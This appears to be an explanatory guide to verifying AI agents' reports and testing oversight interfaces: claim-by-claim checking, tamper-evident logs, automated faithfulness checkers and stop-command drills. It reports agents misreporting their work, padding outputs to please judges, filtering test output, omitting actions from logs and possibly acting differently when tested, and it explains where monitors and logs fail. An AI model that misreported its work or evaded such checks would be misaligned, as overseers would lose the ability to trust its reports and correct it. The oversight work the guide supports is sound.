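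Honesty has spread beyond the examples used in training, which is a reason for optimism. Li and colleagues trained a model to admit wrong answers in a quiz, and it also admitted secret aims. OpenAI's model learned to confess more accurately even though the judge grading its confessions was one it was fooling elsewhere. If telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a lie that survives checking, further training should make models more honest.

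Sceptics respond that training rewards whatever the judge accepts. A model might learn either to report what it knows or to report what someone with the judge's evidence would believe. Both earn the same reward when the judge can identify the truth, but the second earns more when the judge is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a related failure in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from judges without making the predictions more accurate.

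OpenAI's weak-judge experiment is evidence against the sceptics, but only for a fault that anyone can verify once it is pointed out, by counting the words in a sentence. The existing experiments provide little evidence about harder cases, where the judge wouldn't understand the fault even with an explanation.

A better test would vary whether the judge can see evidence that the agent has. In a practice migration, the database tool could report to the agent that 50 rows had failed. In half the runs, the judge's log would also show the failure, and the agent would know whether it did. An agent that reports what it knows should disclose the failure equally often in both halves. If it disclosed 95% of the failures visible to the judge and 40% of the hidden ones, training would have taught it to satisfy the judge. A gap that widened with further training would be stronger evidence of this.

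The test should include kinds of fault absent from training and faults the agent itself caused. Li and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained a model to admit false answers placed in its conversation but did not train it to produce them. An agent that reports planted faults may therefore not report its own. Equal disclosure rates would also be less reassuring if the agent could tell that the migration was only practice.

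Until such results exist, the engineer should give more weight to an admission than to a clean report. An admission gives the engineer something to investigate, and the trained models rarely made false admissions in Li and colleagues' tests. A clean report could mean that the work is sound, that the model missed the fault, or that it has learned which faults the judge will miss.

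## How to check reports and test the interface

After the stop, the migration agent's report still lists 6,200 records as copied. The engineer counts the rows in the new database and finds 5,900. If the engineer trusts the report and resumes from batch 63, the migration will leave 300 customer records in the old database. An overseer therefore needs a routine for checking reports, and should test the whole interface before depending on it in an emergency.

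### Checking a report claim by claim

The routine has four steps:

1. Break the report into claims that could be true or false separately. "I copied 62 batches and retried all three timeouts" contains at least two.
2. For each claim, find the record that would settle it, and note who writes that record.
3. Compare the claim with the record on object, conditions and time.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

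In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends choosing the scope of a claim, the records to check and the decision rule before looking at any evidence. Otherwise, a checker can easily accept whichever record agrees with the report. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails at this stage because no particular record would settle it.

The third step is necessary because a record can be genuine and still not support the claim. Yang and colleagues found examples of each kind of mismatch in real coding sessions:

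- Object: a user wanted an error message to appear on a card, and the agent edited a list on the settings page but reported the change as made to the card.
- Conditions: an agent changing a database's structure passed two tests of its indexes and reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key.
- Time: an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check described the previous version and the new one had not started.

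The engineer must take the same care with the count, running it on the live database rather than the rehearsal copy and using a login that has access to every row. The agent copied about 55 records a minute, so a count taken five or six minutes before the report would fall short by 300 even if the report were accurate. The engineer took this count after the stop had taken effect, and nobody had deleted anything since, so it contradicts the report.

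Comparing customer numbers then shows that the missing records make up the three batches that timed out. The database had cancelled each batch but kept its number on a list of batches received. When the agent retried, the database skipped the batch as a duplicate and returned a success message.

| Claim in the report | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6,200 records copied | 5,900 rows in the new database | Contradicted |
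| All three timeouts retried | Three repeated calls in the harness log | Supported |
| Copied records match the originals | Comparison of every field in the 5,900 rows | Supported for those rows |
| The unexplained error affected no records | Harness log, which cut off the error message | Unverifiable |
| No customer has received the email | Mail service's job list, checked at 16:10 | Supported until 16:10 |

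A matching count would not have been enough to support the first claim, because the total would still have been 6,200 if the agent had copied one batch twice and missed another. The engineer has to compare the individual records, which a program can do quickly for 10,000 rows.

Every claim should start as "unverifiable." In *PRIME* (2026), a system for checking agents' conclusions, each item in a ledger begins as unknown, and only a registered check can change it to true or false. Anyone who has the ledger and the rules can confirm, without trusting the agent, that a conclusion follows from them, but can't tell from the ledger whether the checks observed the world correctly.

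One exception can contradict a claim about every action, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the records. Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. One email without an approval disproves this if the list of approvals is complete. The firm lost the approval records for the hour of another email in a storage migration, so the claim about that email is unverifiable. The missing record doesn't show that no one approved it.

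Checking each claim also can't reveal what a report leaves out. To find omissions, the engineer should go through the harness log and the database and check whether each error, skipped batch and outside job appears in the report. Otherwise, an agent could pass every check by making very few claims.

### Which evidence to use first

| Evidence | What it shows best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
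| Direct query of the affected system | Its present state | Wrong database, hidden rows, or changes since the agent finished |
| Harness log | The calls the agent made, their times and their results | Shortened results, or work done outside the harness |
| Files and test output | What the agent produced, and how it behaved in the test | The agent may have written the file, chosen the test or filtered the output |
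| The model's explanation | Plans, doubts and reasons | Any of the errors in self-reports |

The order suits most questions about effects. The harness log ranks below a direct query because it can record success for a batch that never arrived, as it did three times here. Test output ranks lower still because the agent often controls what the test covers and how much of the output is kept. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but the tool can print the same line when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

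Some questions call for a different order. If the engineer wants to know whether the agent tried to delete anything, the harness log is a better source than the database, because a refused deletion leaves all the rows in place. If the task was to write a file, the file itself is the affected system.

A direct query may not show who made a change, either. The two subagents share one credential, so the database records their writes under the same account. Separate credentials would let the engineer trace a faulty batch to one subagent and revoke only its access.

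### What a signed log proves

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open protocol that uses such a log for work shared by people and agents. A service called the coordinator receives every message, such as an assignment, an approval or an override. It checks the sender's authority and the workspace's policy, then records the message and changes the state of the work in a single step. The log should therefore contain every change the coordinator accepted and none that it refused. A rollback adds a corrective entry and leaves the original in place, so an overseer can still see what went wrong.

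In its basic form, CHAP needs only an ordered log. Optional additions link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from some data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so do all the later ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this decades-old technique to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping. However, someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash from that entry on. To detect this, another party has to hold a copy of a recent hash. If the engineer saved one at 15:00, it can reveal changes to entries logged up to then, but not to later ones.

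CHAP can also have participants sign their own messages, so that a coordinator under an attacker's control can't forge an approval by the engineer. The coordinator could still drop the engineer's message, but the engineer would have the original. It could also show different histories to different people, so Shahid and colleagues recommend depositing hashes with a transparency service that someone else runs.

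None of this establishes that an entry is true. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP doesn't protect against a person approving something without reading it or an agent inventing a citation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that anchoring a record to a blockchain doesn't by itself prove that its contents are correct or that anyone authorised the action.

A signed log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. If the migration agent schedules an email from inside a script and the harness logs only that the script ran, the email will be missing from the log even though every signature is valid.

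Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in one history, and in another also sends a third without approval but leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so a checker that reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "unverifiable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is equally valid in both. The proof assumes that agents omit actions but never invent them. If an agent also faked tool calls, an outside record would be even more necessary.

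Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The service that receives an action can keep this outside record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), services issue receipts for agents' calls, and the agent's owner can retrieve them. The mail service's receipt would have revealed the hidden email. But if an agent uses only services that don't issue receipts, its list will be empty, just as if it had done nothing. A service could also collude with the agent's operator to issue false receipts.

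The right record also depends on who is checking. The engineer can treat the harness log as independent, because the model can't alter it. A customer who doubts the company's account has less reason to accept that log, since the company runs the harness.

### An automated checker

Checking every claim by hand would take a long time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do part of the job. It takes an agent's complete report and the record of the session up to that point, including the conversation, tool calls and tool results. It extracts the report's claims, looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason.

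Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a baseline on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had labelled. Both used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and received the same inputs. The baseline's prompt was a one-sentence request to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
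| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the two labels. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, so its macro-F1 of 93.06% overstates how well it catches errors. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of these and the baseline about 195. The baseline's result suggests that just asking a strong model to look for errors is a poor substitute for a structured check, although the comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design made the difference.

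In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing some software had created a certain file. The file had been absent before, and the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, which the human labellers accepted as normal behaviour. An overseer might welcome FaithDetector's strictness before an irreversible step but find it tiresome elsewhere.

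The test excluded claims that couldn't be checked against the session records, so the scores don't show how FaithDetector handles unverifiable ones. All the reports came from public coding projects. FaithDetector also reads only the session's records, not the affected system. In the migration, those records contain three false success messages from the database, so such a checker could easily have accepted the figure of 6,200.

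*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that runs its own checks on finished work and saves the evidence, including a list of unresolved issues. On 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it agreed with the official results more often than the best rival that used a language model as a judge. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that broke a stated condition. The system saved an example of the failure that an engineer could rerun instead of trusting the system's verdict.

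### What the error rates mean for one report

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and 37% of them are unfaithful, which is about the rate in Yang and colleagues' sample. A checker that catches 90% of the unfaithful reports and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones would miss 37 of the 370 unfaithful reports and pass about 598 of the 630 faithful ones. About 6% of the unflagged reports would therefore still be unfaithful.

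The same checker gives very different results when the agent's error rate changes.

| Unfaithful reports per 1,000 | Missed | Faithful reports wrongly flagged | Unflagged reports that are unfaithful | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 48 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 370 | 37 | 32 | 5.8% | 9% |
| 630 | 63 | 19 | 15% | 3% |

Half the checker's flags are false if the agent is usually accurate, and an overseer may start to ignore them. If the agent is usually wrong, 15% of the reports that pass the check are unfaithful. A designer therefore has to measure the agent's error rate on the actual job as well as the checker's error rate.

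These figures are for whole reports, while FaithDetector's are for single claims. Reports in the test averaged nearly six claims. If false alarms are independent, then at a rate of 2.24% per claim, about 13% of entirely faithful six-claim reports would get at least one false flag.

The acceptable error rate depends on the decision. A report that the checker didn't flag may be good enough for deciding which task to look at next. But the engineer should query the new database before deleting the old copies of the customer records, whatever the checker found.

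### Could an overseer ignore self-reports?

An overseer could decide to use only independent records. Checking a self-report takes time, and its most important claims have to be checked against a record anyway. A confident summary can also influence its reader, and the language-model judges in Advani's study tended to accept such summaries as evidence. If the engineer would count the rows regardless, the agent's figure of 6,200 seems to add only a risk of being misled.

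This argument is mostly right for finished actions and their effects. An interface can show the row count without a report from the model, and it should do so wherever a direct query is possible.

But records don't contain the model's plans, doubts or reasons. The migration agent was unsure whether a blank phone number meant the customer had no phone. The database shows only the value the agent wrote, so a guess looks the same as a fact. The agent also intends to delete the old records next, but the harness log won't show this until the agent requests the deletion. An engineer who ignored self-reports would miss the warning about phone numbers and any chance to correct the plan early.

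A report can also help an overseer find the relevant records. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that reviewers with a detailed log still have to work out which actions matter for a particular conclusion. Their system links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. The engineer could follow a link from "all three timeouts retried" to three log entries instead of reading thousands.

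The sensible compromise is to let a self-report add checks but never remove them. The engineer investigates any doubt the agent reports, and still does every check the decision requires when it reports no problems. The interface can support this by showing the recorded facts above the model's account, so that the engineer sees the recorded figure of 5,900 before the model's figure of 6,200.

### Missing records and shared errors

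Subagents often cause gaps in the records. Smyth and colleagues found that agents' command-line programs store subagent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect those records separately and merge them before measuring which files an agent had read. Otherwise, they would have counted as unread any files that only a subagent had opened, and could have accused an honest agent of overclaiming. Missing a subagent's actions is more dangerous, because an unlogged subagent might make a change that appears in no report or log.

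The engineer can look for gaps by comparing the database with the harness log. A batch in the database with no matching call in the log suggests that something is writing to the database without being logged. A call logged as successful with no matching rows in the database suggests that the success was falsely reported. Numbering the log entries in order also reveals deleted entries, but not actions that were never logged. If a gap remains, the interface should mark every claim that depends on the missing records as unverifiable.

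A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same model, they may misread an ambiguous database message in the same way. Adding a second checker also helps less if the two checkers tend to miss the same reports. Suppose each misses 10% of unfaithful reports. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of unfaithful reports. If the second checker misses half of the reports that the first one missed, both miss 5%.

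Yang and colleagues warn that their human labels may share errors with FaithDetector, which would make its scores too high. They also warn that training an agent against an imperfect checker could teach it to evade the checker, so a developer should keep at least one checker out of training. Simple programs are also useful because counting rows, for example, doesn't rely on a language model's understanding. The count can still be wrong if a model wrote the query and nobody reviewed it.

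### An acceptance test

Before the real migration, the company should rehearse it on a copy of the system and create the problems the interface is supposed to handle.

| Drill | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded discrepancy | Removes 300 copied rows after the database confirms them | The interface marks the agent's count as contradicted before anyone resumes |
| Missing log | Deletes an hour of harness entries | Claims that depend on that hour become unverifiable |
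| Stop in mid-batch | Sends the command while both subagents are writing | The state reads "stopping" until no transaction is open |
| Stop during a long call | Sends the command while the model waits for a script | The harness halts the script without waiting for the model |
| Stop with outside work queued | Sends the command just after the agent schedules an email | The email stays on the screen as pending |
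| Late redirection | Excludes closed accounts when a batch containing some is about to go | No closed account arrives after the redirection takes effect |
| Lost connection | Cuts the link to the harness, then restores it | The state becomes unknown, and the log has no gap after reconnection |
| Stale capability list | Narrows the credential while the interface holds an old list | The harness checks again before any irreversible call |
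| Crashed control layer | Kills the process that approves tool calls | No further calls go through |

The seeded discrepancies need checking too, or the migration's testers might blame the interface for missing one that nobody could have found. Smyth and colleagues checked each defect they planted in their file reviews in three ways. A model that saw only the relevant files had to find the defect, it had to stop reporting the defect once they removed it, and every file they listed as relevant had to be necessary for finding it. The testers could do the same with records in place of files.

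Zhao proposes a similar test for audits but did not run it. The tester starts with complete records and known violations, then deletes fields or whole records and signs the shortened log again. The test scores correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable", false accusations and the time each check takes. Scoring the undecidable cases is useful because a checker that guesses confidently could otherwise do well.

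Redirection should have its own drill because an agent may accept a new instruction and still act on the old one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. The tester should therefore check which accounts arrive instead of relying on the agent's reply.

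Lost connections can also split a log in two. Shahid and colleagues describe two coordinators that lose contact with each other and both keep accepting messages. When the connection returns, the hashes show that the histories differ, but a person still has to decide which one to follow, so the drill should include that decision.

Qin and colleagues made their robot system halt all actions by default when its control layer crashes, and they acknowledge that halting could cause failures in time-sensitive work. Halting is probably right for the migration, as long as the database cancels any half-written batch.

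The company should measure at least the following:

- the share of seeded discrepancies that the overseer or the checker finds, and the number of false alarms;
- the share of unverifiable claims that the interface marks as such;
- the time from a stop command until it takes effect, including the worst case;
- any change that occurs after the interface shows "stopped";
- the time until the interface shows that a connection is lost or an answer is out of date;
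- the overseer's decision in each drill, whether it was right, and how long it took.

### How many drills are enough

If the stop command passes 300 independent drills without a failure, the company can have 95% confidence that the command's failure rate is below about 1%. A command that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 drills, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean drills, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000.

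A single failure in the 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the company then fixes the fault, it should start the count again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

A 1% limit on failed stops may be too high. At that rate, a company that stops agents 40 times a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure each year.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. If the tester stops the agent 300 times at the same point in the same batch, the result applies mostly to that point. The company can't assume that the overall limit holds for each kind of drill. If it divides the 300 drills equally among six kinds, it has only 50 of each, and 50 clean drills put an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate for that kind.

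The drills must also resemble real use. A test database with no other users won't show how long a stop takes when hundreds of people are working in the live one. The drills should also test stops at different moments, since a stop that works between batches may fail in the middle of one.

Finally, the agent must not behave differently because it recognises a test. The risk of this is small for a stop that the harness enforces without the model, and larger for anything that depends on the agent's reports. The company can reduce the risk by running some unannounced drills during ordinary, easily reversed work and comparing the agent's reports with those from obvious tests. CHAP's "shadow" mode, which records an agent's output without delivering it, can also collect results on realistic tasks before anyone relies on them. None of these methods proves that the agent can't tell tests from real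 work.

### A test with simulated approvals

In simulation, Qin and colleagues' override interface blocked every unapproved high-risk request, but approvals were given at random, regardless of whether an action was wise. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 40 of them dangerous, and a coin toss decides each approval. On average, 20 dangerous requests go ahead, yet the system still scores 100% because it blocks every request that the coin rejected. The score shows that the gate follows the approval signal, which a designer does need to confirm, but not that a person would reject the dangerous requests, understand the information on the screen or answer in time.

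Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing through the system's checks, but the proof doesn't show that the checks make the right decision. In the same simulation, the checks wrongly allowed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions.

To test human judgement, the company would need real overseers to use the interface. It could give each engineer 100 requests from a rehearsed migration, 20 of them harmful, such as deleting old records before anyone has counted the new ones. Some engineers would see the agent's explanation beside the records, and others only the records. The company would then compare how many harmful requests each group approved, how many sound ones it refused, and how long it took. Some of the harmful requests should come late in a long session, when people are tired.

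A perfect score of 20 correct refusals from one engineer would only suggest that this person's rate of harmful approvals is below about 14%, even if the decisions were independent. The company would need many more decisions from several people, and would have to repeat the test after any major change to the agent or the screen.
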